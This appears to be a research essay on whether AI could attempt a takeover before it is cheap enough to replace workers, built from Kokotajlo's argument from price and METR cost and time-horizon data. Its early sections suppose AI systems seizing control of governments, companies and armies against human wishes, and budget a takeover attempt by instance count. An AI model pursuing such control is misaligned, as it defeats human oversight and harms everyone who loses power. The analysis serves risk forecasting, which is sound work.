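# Whether AI Could Attempt a Takeover Before It Is Cheap Enough to Replace Workers

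## Why price could hold back job displacement but not a takeover

An AI company trains a model once and then runs many copies, each of which uses chips and electricity for as long as it works. The cost of running a copy limits who can use the model and how widely. Two possible consequences of advanced AI depend on that cost in different ways: employers might replace workers with AI across much of the economy, and AI systems might gain control over governments, companies and armies against the wishes of the people who run them.

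Mass job losses may not come before an AI takeover attempt and give everyone a warning, and price is one reason. Replacing workers across an economy takes AI that costs less than the workers do and runs in very large numbers. A takeover attempt might need only a few copies, which a government or a rich company could afford even if each were very expensive. AI capable of both could therefore exist for a while at a price that hardly any employer would pay.

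Such a period might last weeks or years, or might never occur, depending on a few quantities, most of which people can estimate at least roughly.

### Terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, defines inference as the process in which an AI generates outputs from a given input by applying what it learnt in training. Inference cost is the cost of running a model on a task. For the company that owns the chips, this is mainly hardware and electricity; for a customer, it is the price charged. An instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own stream of tasks. Developers increasingly get better results by using more computation each time they run a model, which is called inference scaling. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this means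 fewer copies of a new model can run at once. It also raises the price of the first human-level systems, which Ord says could cost more than people for a period.

AI reaches wage parity on a piece of work when it can do that work to the same standard for what an employer would pay a person. In the United States, an hour of civilian work cost employers an average of $49.46 in June 2026, with $33.85 going to wages and the rest to benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Fifty dollars an hour is a convenient benchmark, but it is only an average. AI that costs $80 an hour would be cheaper than a surgeon but more expensive than a cashier, so different kinds of work reach parity at different times.

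AI may be able to do a job without being worth using for it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computation. Even in that economy, people may still do some of the work because the chips are more valuable elsewhere.

Displacement here means employers using AI in place of people on a scale that lowers employment or wages across many occupations. Economists often use the word more narrowly to mean machines taking over particular tasks, an effect that new tasks for people may offset. Displacement in the broader sense has not happened yet. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers and found no widespread job displacement through June 2026. It did find that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower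 than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers.

A takeover means AI systems gaining control over human institutions, against human wishes, in a way people cannot reverse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith prefers the phrase "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests one coordinated effort, whereas many AIs with different aims could end up holding all the power between them. He does not count voluntary transfers of power, but they can make a later loss of control easier. In some of his cases, people have given an AI almost no power to begin with, while in others they have already put AIs in charge of companies, courts and armies. Where AIs already run most of society's functions, they have presumably replaced many workers before any takeover. The argument from price concerns AIs that people have given much less power.

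The last term, the point of no return, is the moment after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent a takeover, even if nobody can see it yet. The term comes from AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, which argues that this is the date worth predicting because it may fall years before any AI is visibly in charge. People may also lose their influence gradually over several years. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but rival developers will soon release their own and nobody can persuade them of the danger in time. In another, the economy is full of weaker AIs that make so much money that slowing their development has become politically impossible. AI in that economy must already have been worth its price in a good deal of paid work, so not all of his examples put the point of no return before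 commercial success.

### Kokotajlo's argument from price

Kokotajlo (2020) made an early version of the argument in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. The post criticized a habit among AI forecasters of using world economic growth to measure how close transformative AI is. It argued that the point of no return could easily come before growth accelerates, and gave price as one of several reasons.

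A new capability tends to appear first in a very expensive AI, and the price then falls as computation gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient. Accelerating the whole economy may require automating many jobs, which requires AI that is cheaper than people, but gaining political power might not require AI that cheap. A single very capable AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to act as the power behind a political faction. No employer would pay that much for ordinary work, since it comes to about $42,000 an hour, roughly 840 times what an average American worker costs. But many governments and some companies could afford the $365 million a year.

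In the post's other example, a government joins forces with a leading technology company, takes over the country's major computing centres, and builds a human-level AI so large that it costs $10,000 per hour of subjective thought (the amount of thinking a person does in an hour). The AI is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour. It is capable enough to carry the world past the point of no return, yet the economy changes little until the AI becomes much cheaper or much more capable. Limited computing power and restrictions on the AI slow economic change further.

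Kokotajlo gave other reasons that would apply even if AI cost nothing to run. The skills that win political or military contests might be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy. Designing products and building factories takes years. Regulation might keep AI out of much of the economy. Kokotajlo also drew an analogy with European conquests that preceded the acceleration of growth. So if mass automation is slow, that alone will not show that price was the cause.

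Kokotajlo labelled the post a strong opinion, lightly held, and wrote that the arguments "aren't conclusive" and that the point of no return could also arrive just as growth accelerates, or years afterwards. He was more confident that the two events are only loosely connected. In a later review he stood by the post and went further, judging that most of the risk lies in scenarios where the point of no return comes first. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose views Kokotajlo disputes in the post, was not convinced. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano expects companies to turn AI into products far faster than they did with earlier technologies, so that each generation has time to affect the economy before a much better one replaces it.

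Another objection is that AI may have several ways to cause a point of no return but has many more ways to be economically useful, so some economic effect should show up earlier. Kokotajlo answers with a rough model in the Center on Long-Term Risk version of *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that faster growth requires automating 30% of the tasks people do. By the time AI has reached that share, it may well have mastered enough tasks to make at least one point of no return possible. This makes a stronger case that a takeover could precede an economic boom than that it could precede job displacement, because AI could take over 10 or 20% of tasks, and put many people out of work, without visibly speeding up world growth.

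### The two conditions

The argument compares two costs, and simple inequalities make clear what each depends on.

An employer's choice comes first. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, state it formally: a producer gives a task to AI exactly when the full cost of an acceptable result is no higher than the cost of having a person do it. The full cost includes failed attempts and the time people spend on review and correction. For an hour's worth of human work, this becomes

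c + r × w ≤ w, or equivalently c ≤ (1 − r) × w

where c is the computing cost of getting the work done acceptably, w is what a worker costs per hour, and r is the fraction of an hour that a person still spends checking the result. Suppose a worker costs $50 an hour. If checking takes 12 minutes, the computing must cost no more than $40. If it takes 48 minutes, the limit is $10.

Displacement needs this condition to hold across millions of jobs at once, which is harder than meeting it for one. In Esposito and Zhang's model, computing power gets more expensive as employers demand more of it, which leaves fewer tasks worth automating. In Restrepo's model, wages end up tied to the cost of the computation that would replace the worker, so some people might keep their jobs by accepting less pay, which still counts as displacement in the sense used here. If computing power grows without limit, as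 Restrepo also assumes, high prices can only delay the point at which AI does all the work that continued growth depends on, though people may still work alongside it.

For a takeover attempt, the condition is

N × h × T ≤ B

where N is the number of instances, h is the cost of running one instance for an hour, T is the number of hours, and B is the largest sum that some actor can put towards it. The wage appears nowhere. Nor does anyone have to make a profit on each hour of work. Meeting the condition means only that an attempt is affordable; the AI must also be capable of succeeding and inclined to try.

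Take Kokotajlo's $10,000 an hour, and assume that an instance thinks at human speed, so that an hour of thought takes an hour. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year. Replacing a million workers would then cost 1,000,000 × 2,000 × $10,000, or $20 trillion a year. The workers themselves cost about $99 billion at the American average, some 200 times less. Ten instances running day and night for a year come to 10 × 8,760 × $10,000, or about $0.9 billion. The same sums at other prices are:

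| Cost of one instance per hour | Replacing a million workers for a year | Ten instances running nonstop for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $41,667 (a million dollars a day) | $83 trillion | $3.7 billion |
| $10,000 | $20 trillion | $0.9 billion |
| $1,000 | $2 trillion | $88 million |
| $50 | $100 billion | $4.4 million |

An instance that thinks ten times as fast as a person, at the same price per hour of thought, would cost ten times as much per hour of real time and do ten times as much work. Ten such instances would cost about $9 billion a year, still a tiny fraction of the cost of replacing the workers.

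The contrast comes almost entirely from the number of hours. A million workers supply two billion hours a year, and ten instances supply 87,600. But ten is an assumption, and the argument depends heavily on it. For an instance that works at human speed, h and c are about the same, and the two conditions combine into one:

(1 − r) × w < c ≤ B ÷ (N × T)

Prices in this range are too high for employers to replace workers with AI but low enough for a takeover attempt. If an attempt has a budget of $1 billion and needs ten instances running for a year, the upper limit is about $11,400 an hour per instance, so the range is very wide. If it needs 100,000 instances, the limit falls to $1.14 an hour. AI that cheap would already have undercut most workers, provided it needed little checking, so the range would no longer exist. At the average American labour cost of $49.46 an hour, $1 billion keeps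 about 2,300 instances running for a year. If an attempt needed many more than that and nobody would spend more than $1 billion, AI would become cheap enough to replace workers before it became cheap enough for a takeover attempt.

The wait could be short even if the range of prices is wide, because it depends on how fast prices fall. AI that starts at $10,000 an hour has to become about 200 times cheaper to match the cost of the average worker.

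### The estimates the comparison needs

Putting real numbers into the two conditions takes six estimates, in this order:

1. What an hour of AI work costs now, for models close to the best available.
2. Whether an employer would replace a worker at that price, after paying for failed attempts and human checking.
3. How many instances the world's chips can run, since displacement needs millions of them even when each is cheap.
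4. How many instances a takeover attempt would need and for how long, which is the hardest of the six to pin down because nobody has observed one.
5. What that many instances would cost, and whether a company, a government or the AI itself could cover the bill.
6. How quickly the price of a new capability falls, which turns a gap in price into a gap in time.

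## Working out what an hour of AI work costs

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word, while employers pay people by the hour. To put the two on one scale, divide what a model's tokens cost on a task by the time a skilled person would need for the same task:

cost per human-equivalent hour = (tokens read × price per token read + tokens written × price per token written) ÷ hours a skilled person would need

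Suppose an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor) reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 while repairing a program. Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, so the repair would cost $9. If a skilled programmer would have needed three hours, the AI would cost $3 for each hour of human work it replaced.

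These are hours of human work, however long the AI takes. If the agent finishes in 20 minutes, running it costs $27 per hour of real time. An employer comparing the cost of AI with a worker's wage would use the $3 figure, which is c in the conditions above. The cost of running a few instances around the clock depends on the $27 figure, which is h.

The answer also depends on whose price is used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost twice as much on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, which would make the work $6 an hour. The cost to a developer that runs its own model differs from both figures. Employers also pay for failed attempts, so if half of all attempts fail, each success costs twice as much. Some work has costs beyond tokens, such as the chips an AI uses for experiments. The choice of task can matter most, because a typical task may cost a few cents while one at the edge of a model's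 ability may cost hundreds of dollars.

### Ord's hourly cost

Most of the evidence comes from tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to each model's decline. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve falls to a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though the model itself may need much less time.

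METR aims to measure the best a model can do, so it increases spending on each model until more money stops improving the results. That makes the horizon a poor guide to what is affordable. In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether costs were growing faster than the horizon. If horizons and costs both triple each year, AI stays at the same multiple of human cost. If costs grow faster, the best AI becomes less competitive with people even as it becomes more capable.

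Ord worked from a chart that METR published with its test of OpenAI's GPT-5. The horizontal axis shows how much a model may spend on a task, and the vertical axis shows its time horizon at that level of spending. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The line for human workers is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. Each model's curve rises and then flattens as spending increases.

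He drew lines of constant hourly cost across this chart. If C is the cost of a task, T its length and k the hourly cost, then C = k × T, so log T = log C − log k. Every line therefore has a slope of 1, and the lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left.

For each model, one of these lines touches the curve without crossing it. That line gives the model's lowest hourly cost, and Ord calls the point where it touches the sweet spot. Spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1% before the sweet spot and by less than 1% after it. Ord also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so lengthening the horizon by 1% takes 10% more money. He admits that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves look flat.

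At their sweet spots, the models cost between $0.40 an hour, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 4, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour at best. On harder tasks the models cost far more:

| Model | Hourly cost on easier tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (90-minute tasks) |

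For GPT-5, this comes to about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, which is 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. On tasks at its full horizon length, o3 costs nearly three times as much as the engineer and fails half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, AI will be impractically expensive when it first reaches each new horizon, and ordinary users will have to wait for the price to fall. The argument from price depends on such a delay.

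The highest cost estimates are all for OpenAI models, and METR seemed to have based them on the costs of an earlier model, o1. The true costs might be several times lower, so Ord advised against relying too heavily on the finding that some models cost as much as people. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, although longer horizons still go with higher token use. The sample was also small, and Ord judged the trend by eye without calculating it or plotting it against release dates.

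Part of the curves' shape may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for spending, a model's hourly cost would fall steeply as tasks lengthened from 2 to 30 minutes and climb afterwards, even if its efficiency had not changed.

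### Bigger tasks or more lavish spending

The cost of using AI can grow because it does bigger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or because it spends more relative to what a person would cost on the same task. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argued that only the second brings AI closer to being uneconomic, and used the term "inference scaling" only for that case. If AI does a task that would take a person two hours for $4, and one that would take 20 hours for $40, both cost $2 per hour of human work.

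Greenblatt expects a model's horizon to grow in proportion to its budget at first, as a person's does, until extra money achieves less and less. With a better model, the growth stays proportional up to a larger budget. On this view, much of the growth in bills is harmless, because companies can repeat this kind of progress without approaching human cost. He illustrated the idea with made-up data and said only that he suspected most progress in 2025 fitted it. The exceptions probably include some of the advances behind AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which seem to have come from using far more computation relative to human cost.

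Ord replied under the post that in the early part of METR's curves, horizons seem to grow faster than spending, in some cases as about its fifth power, judging by eye. But a newer model does not always beat an older one on every budget. The curves for OpenAI's reasoning models cross, so o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 on a small budget. Even when a newer model is better throughout, its sweet spot can come at a higher hourly cost than its predecessor's. Ord agreed that one kind of inference scaling is a problem and another is fine, but doubted that Greenblatt had found the right way to separate them. Greenblatt agreed that there might be a cleaner way.

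Greenblatt pointed out a more serious problem with the chart. METR's curves show how far a model had got when its spending reached each level in a run with a larger budget, which may not be the best it could do for that amount. An agent that expects to have plenty of money may leave essential steps until late, as GPT-5 did, and so appear to achieve little on a small budget. It might do much better if told to work cheaply. Ord accepted the point, which casts doubt on his sweet spots in particular because they depend on what models achieve early in a run.

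### The cost ratio

A reply to Ord, published later in 2026, used METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. It calculated the cost of each run by multiplying the number of tokens by the model's list price per token, then divided that by what a person would have cost on the same task to get a cost ratio. A ratio of 0.03 means the AI cost 3% as much as a person.

The author took each model's successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon and found the median ratio of AI cost to human cost. For the best recent models it was about 3%, or about $3.60 an hour using Ord's figure of $120 an hour for an engineer. The ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours, and it was no higher for longer successful tasks than for shorter ones.

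A further test put a ceiling on spending. For tasks of a given length, the author multiplied the probability that a model succeeds by the probability that a successful run stays under the ceiling. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. From 2024 onwards, it doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under every ceiling the author tried, from 1/4 to 1/32 of human cost, and about as fast with no ceiling. If heavy spending had driven progress, a low ceiling should have slowed it. The lowest ceilings ruled out some models, but enough others stayed under them to keep up the pace.

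The reply also explains why Ord's figures were so much higher. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. This is because METR calculates a horizon by fitting one curve to tasks of every length, so a success on an eight-hour task raises a model's horizon even when that horizon is only two hours. Successes on such long tasks are expensive, and the horizon cannot reach its full length until the budget is large enough to pay for them. Ord's method then divides this large budget by the much shorter horizon, in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by about an hour and a half.

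The reply's author applied a simplified version of the method to updated data and got hourly costs of $5 to $59. These were 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. An error that large is a problem in itself, and because it varies so much between models, it could also produce a rising trend where none exists.

The 3% figure has weaknesses of its own, and the reply acknowledges most of them:

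- It comes from successful runs only. Adding failures raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily even when they fail, but made little difference for most other models.
- Among tasks of the same length, AI may succeed mainly on those that happen to be cheap. This probably matters less at the 80% horizon, where models complete most tasks, and ratios there were also well below 1.
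- METR's records give only the total number of tokens, so the author assumed that models read and write equal amounts. The assumption came close in the few runs with known costs. For an agent that mostly reads, it overstates the bill: in the example at the start of this section, it would turn $3 an hour into $6.60.

The human side of the ratio is uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates of human working time are wrong by as much as working times vary between people. An error of that size would put the true ratio between about 1.3% and 7%. The doubling time barely changed in any version of the analysis.

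The reply has the better evidence on the price of work that AI already does successfully, because it uses the costs of individual runs, covers more models, and does not depend on the chart that Greenblatt criticized. But this evidence cannot rule out that a new ability first appears at a very high price. If a model fails at a task with $5 to spend and would succeed with $5,000, a record of successful runs will not include that task until somebody spends the $5,000. The reply accepts that the first AI with human-level intelligence may cost more than people, and expects cheap versions to follow soon after. It also notes that spending more could only make abilities arrive earlier. Anyone willing to pay far above the going wage might then have them before ordinary employers do.

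Epoch AI, a research group, objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, and so left out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. That drop in cost affects how long such an advantage would last.

### METR's expenditure horizon

Time horizons and cost ratios suit tasks that a model either completes or fails, but in much research and engineering, further work keeps improving the result. For this kind of work, METR introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026. It is based on comparing how much people and an AI each improve the result with the same budget. At present, AI tends to do better with a small budget and people with a large one. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which they do equally well. If A(x) and H(x) are the improvements that AI and people make with x dollars, it is the largest x for which A(x) ≥ H(x).

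METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their improvements, which took roughly 140 hours and produced a total gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were lower than what the contestants remembered. The final figure was about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR considers the number highly uncertain, partly because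 it leaves out the work behind published papers that gave contestants some of their ideas.

For the AI side, METR ran six models as agents, starting from a record training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 H100 chips for experiments. Training times vary by chance between runs, so METR checked every claimed improvement by repeating it at least 40 times.

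The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and about $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, each roughly what one or two human contributions would achieve. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to accept, but thought most were minor adjustments of little use for other models.

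The result is sensitive to the estimate of human cost. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120 if people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The result also comes from one problem with one setup, and some of the earlier records already included improvements made by AI. METR did not test people and AI working together, which might do better than either alone.

### Why AI can be cheap and still fall behind

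A cost ratio of 3% seems hard to reconcile with an expenditure horizon of a few thousand dollars. If AI is more than 30 times cheaper than people, it is not obvious why people should overtake it once spending reaches $3,000.

The cost ratio compares the cost of a result that AI has achieved with what people would have charged for it. The expenditure horizon compares the results that AI and people achieve on the same budget. AI can be far cheaper than people for everything it manages to do and still reach a point where spending more does not improve its results.

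At the expenditure horizon, AI and people have made the same gain for the same money, so GPT-5.5's gain can be calculated from METR's figures. If human progress costs $2,500 for each 1%, GPT-5.5's horizon is $2,300, so it had gained 0.92% by then. If human progress costs $10,000 for each 1%, its horizon is $9,400, so it had gained 0.94%. The extra $7,100 therefore bought about 0.02 percentage points. At METR's main estimate of $2,500 for each 1%, people would have gained about 2.8% for the same money.

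Up to that limit, the model itself was cheap. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents used the chips wastefully. If that share applied to GPT-5.5's first $2,300, tokens cost $230 to $690. Human labor for the same gain would have cost about $2,300, so tokens cost about 10 to 30% as much as labor. This is higher than 3%, but AI was still much cheaper than people. Cheaper experiments would have lowered the total cost further without adding much to the final gain.

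METR compares the pattern to picking apples. A picker who can reach only the lower branches may clear them very quickly, but cannot double the harvest by going round the tree again. Similarly, an AI that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon uses them up, and running it again mostly produces the same ones. People work more slowly but can find more kinds of improvement.

This is a problem for one form of the argument from price. Kokotajlo's example of an AI that costs $10,000 an hour assumes that paying for much more computation can produce a much more capable AI. In the NanoGPT test, the models came close to their best performance on a few thousand dollars, and only a better model could have gone further. If that were true in general, a government that spent a billion dollars on an existing model would get more copies of it but hardly any extra ability from each. A larger model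 that costs more per token could still fit Kokotajlo's example, but neither measure shows how expensive such a model would be.

### Longer horizons and messier work

Spending more on AI seems to help much more in other kinds of work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considers large software projects with results that are easy to check. It tentatively estimates that AI's 50% horizon on such projects is between a month and several years if the AI can spend as much as people would have cost, including on experiments. The 90% horizon is much shorter. At $120 an hour, a month of a person's work costs about $20,000. Spending that much on AI can be worthwhile because an agent that can check whether its program works can keep trying until it does.

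METR also reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The cost of using AI for longer tasks is much less certain. A task that takes an engineer 27 hours costs $3,240 at $120 an hour. AI would do it for about $97 if the 3% ratio still holds, but for $9,450 if AI now costs as much per hour as Ord estimated for o3. The finding that cost ratios were not rising makes the lower figure more plausible, but that finding comes from models with horizons of a few hours.

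Companies' actual bills suggest that useful work often costs more than these tests imply. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. Some heavy users run up bills of over $150,000 a month. One engineer can run many agents at once, so a high bill doesn't rule out a low price per task. But at $3.60 an hour, $150,000 would buy about 42,000 hours of human-equivalent work, or a month's output from some 250 full-time engineers. One person is unlikely to get that much value from the agents. Much of the money probably goes on failed attempts, or on work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

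For some work, AI has no meaningful hourly price yet. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that one of these tasks asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If no attempt succeeds, spending more on further attempts won't buy a success, and dividing the bill by the hours a person would need doesn't give the cost of an hour of useful work.

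Everyday research inside AI companies also seems to be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons at 80% success that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work with estimates of the same models' horizons on METR's tasks, derived from a general index of AI ability. The estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model that can handle a full day's task in METR's tests might therefore manage only about 15 minutes of research work with the same reliability. A few dollars an hour is a fair price for AI on well-defined software tasks, but an employer cannot assume that the same money would replace an hour of a researcher's time.

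## Testing whether an employer would replace a worker at that price

Even at a few dollars an hour, tokens are only part of the cost of replacing a worker with AI.

### The employer's full comparison

Comparing the cost of a machine with the cost of a worker, task by task, is an established approach in economics. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) traces it from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira through later work by Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and others. Under this approach, the same machine can be worth buying where wages are high but not where they are low.

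For AI and a task that would take a worker t hours, the comparison is

(a + q × w) × t ÷ p + F ÷ n + D ≤ w × t

The right-hand side is the cost of the worker, where w covers benefits and other overheads as well as wages. The left-hand side is the cost of using AI:

- a is the computing cost of one attempt, for each hour that a person would need.
- q is the time a person spends checking each attempt, as a share of the task's length.
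- p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so each success takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average.
- F is the cost of integration, which means connecting the AI to the company's data and systems and reorganizing work around it. The company spreads this over n tasks.
- D is the expected cost per task of mistakes that slip through the checks, including any legal liability, beyond what a worker's own mistakes would have cost.

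Without F and D, this comparison is the same as the earlier condition, c + r × w ≤ w, where c = a ÷ p and r = q ÷ p.

Rare mistakes can cancel a large saving. Suppose AI does a one-hour task for $3 that a worker would do for $50, but one time in a hundred it makes an error that the worker would have avoided and that costs the company $5,000. The errors cost $50 per task on average, which is more than the $47 saved.

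### How failure limits the length of a task

AI agents succeed less often at longer tasks, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how fast their success rate falls. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a person would need. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour half-life completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. This pattern would be expected if a long task were a series of steps and failing any step meant failing the task. The rule fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, though Ord considered the evidence only suggestive and did not know whether the rule would hold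 for other kinds of task.

If L is the half-life, then p = 2^(−t/L), and a company that keeps trying until the AI succeeds needs 2^(t/L) attempts on average. Leaving aside checking, integration and mistakes, it pays a × t × 2^(t/L), while a worker would cost w × t. The AI is cheaper when 2^(t/L) is less than w ÷ a, which means

t < L × log₂(w ÷ a)

At the 3% cost ratio from METR's records, w ÷ a is about 33. That is about five doublings, so AI is cheaper on tasks up to about five half-lives long.

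| Task length in half-lives | Chance of success | Average attempts needed | AI cost as a share of the worker's | The same after a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 | 24% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32 | 96% | 10% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 64 | 192% | 19% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 256 | 768% | 77% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 512 | 1,536% | 154% |

A tenfold price cut adds only 3.3 half-lives to the limit on task length. For an agent with a two-hour half-life, that raises the limit from about 10 hours to 17. Doubling the half-life at the old price would raise it to 20 hours. Reaching 20 hours through price alone would require the cost of an attempt to fall from 3% of the worker's cost to 0.09%.

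Reliability therefore matters more than price once AI costs well below the worker's wage. But if a single attempt costs more than paying the worker to do the task, an employer would lose money by using the AI at any task length, even if it never failed. Kokotajlo's $10,000-an-hour AI costs more than the worker for nearly all ordinary work.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. That assumption doesn't hold in METR's data, where an AI that fails a task once will probably fail it again. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) cites a finding from Fithian's work with a co-author that when an AI attempted the same task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

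This can make retrying much more expensive than you would expect from the average success rate. If an agent has a 50% chance on every task, each success takes two attempts on average. If it has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, its overall success rate is still 50%, but it needs an average of 5.6 attempts per task to finish them all. If it always fails on half of the tasks, retrying will never finish them.

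A sensible employer would give up at some point and hand the task to a person. If it does so after one failure, it pays a × t for the AI's attempt, plus w × t if the attempt fails, so trying the AI first saves money whenever a is less than p × w. This gives the same limit as before, five half-lives at a 3% cost ratio, without assuming that attempts are independent. But at that length only one attempt in 32 succeeds, so people still do 31 of every 32 tasks, and the AI replaces hardly anybody even though using it can save money.

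The formula also assumes that spotting a failure costs nothing. If a person has to check each attempt, the limit becomes L × log₂(1 ÷ (a/w + q)), and price matters much less:

| Checking time as a share of the task | Limit at a 3% cost ratio | Limit after a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 half-lives | 8.4 half-lives |
| 5% | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 1.0 |

When checking the AI's work takes a fifth as long as doing the task, making the AI ten times cheaper raises the limit by less than a fifth of a half-life. Even if computing were free, the limit would rise only to 2.3 half-lives. Programmers can often check code by running automatic tests, which helps explain why companies adopted AI agents for software first. Judging a legal strategy or a marketing plan may take nearly as long as writing one.

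Companies can get around part of this problem by dividing long jobs into short ones. If a company splits a job of five half-lives into five equal pieces and can test each piece at no cost before starting the next, each piece needs two attempts on average. The whole job then costs 6% of what a worker would, compared with 96% if it is left undivided. Each step may also be easier when the task is shorter. Zhao asked two AI models to carry out the same procedure at two lengths, and in all four experiments their accuracy on the shared first steps was lower when the task was twice as long. The largest single cause seems to have been the longer lists that the models had to read. Dividing a job helps only if somebody can specify the pieces and tell whether each is right, which is hard when the quality of the work depends on how the pieces fit together.

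The assumption of a constant failure rate has also turned out to be too simple. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a February 2026 post, Ord accepted Gus Hamilton's reanalysis, in which every model's failure rate appeared to fall as a task went on. The chance of success becomes p = 2^(−(t/L)^k), where t is the task's length, L is the 50% horizon, and k is about 0.6 for AI and 0.37 for people. Setting k to 1 gives the half-life model. With k at 0.6 and free checking, the limit on task length at a 3% cost ratio rises from five times the 50% horizon to about 15 times, and a tenfold price cut raises it to about 35 times. If checking costs 20% as much as the human's work, the limit is only 3.5 times the horizon, and the same price cut raises it to 4 times.

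These larger numbers probably overstate how much retries help. Zhao proves that a curve like METR's cannot show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, because the same curve would appear if the failure rate were constant within each task but higher for some tasks than others. In that case, an employer would soon finish the easy tasks and then pay for repeated failures on the hard ones. The agreement between repeated attempts also suggests this.

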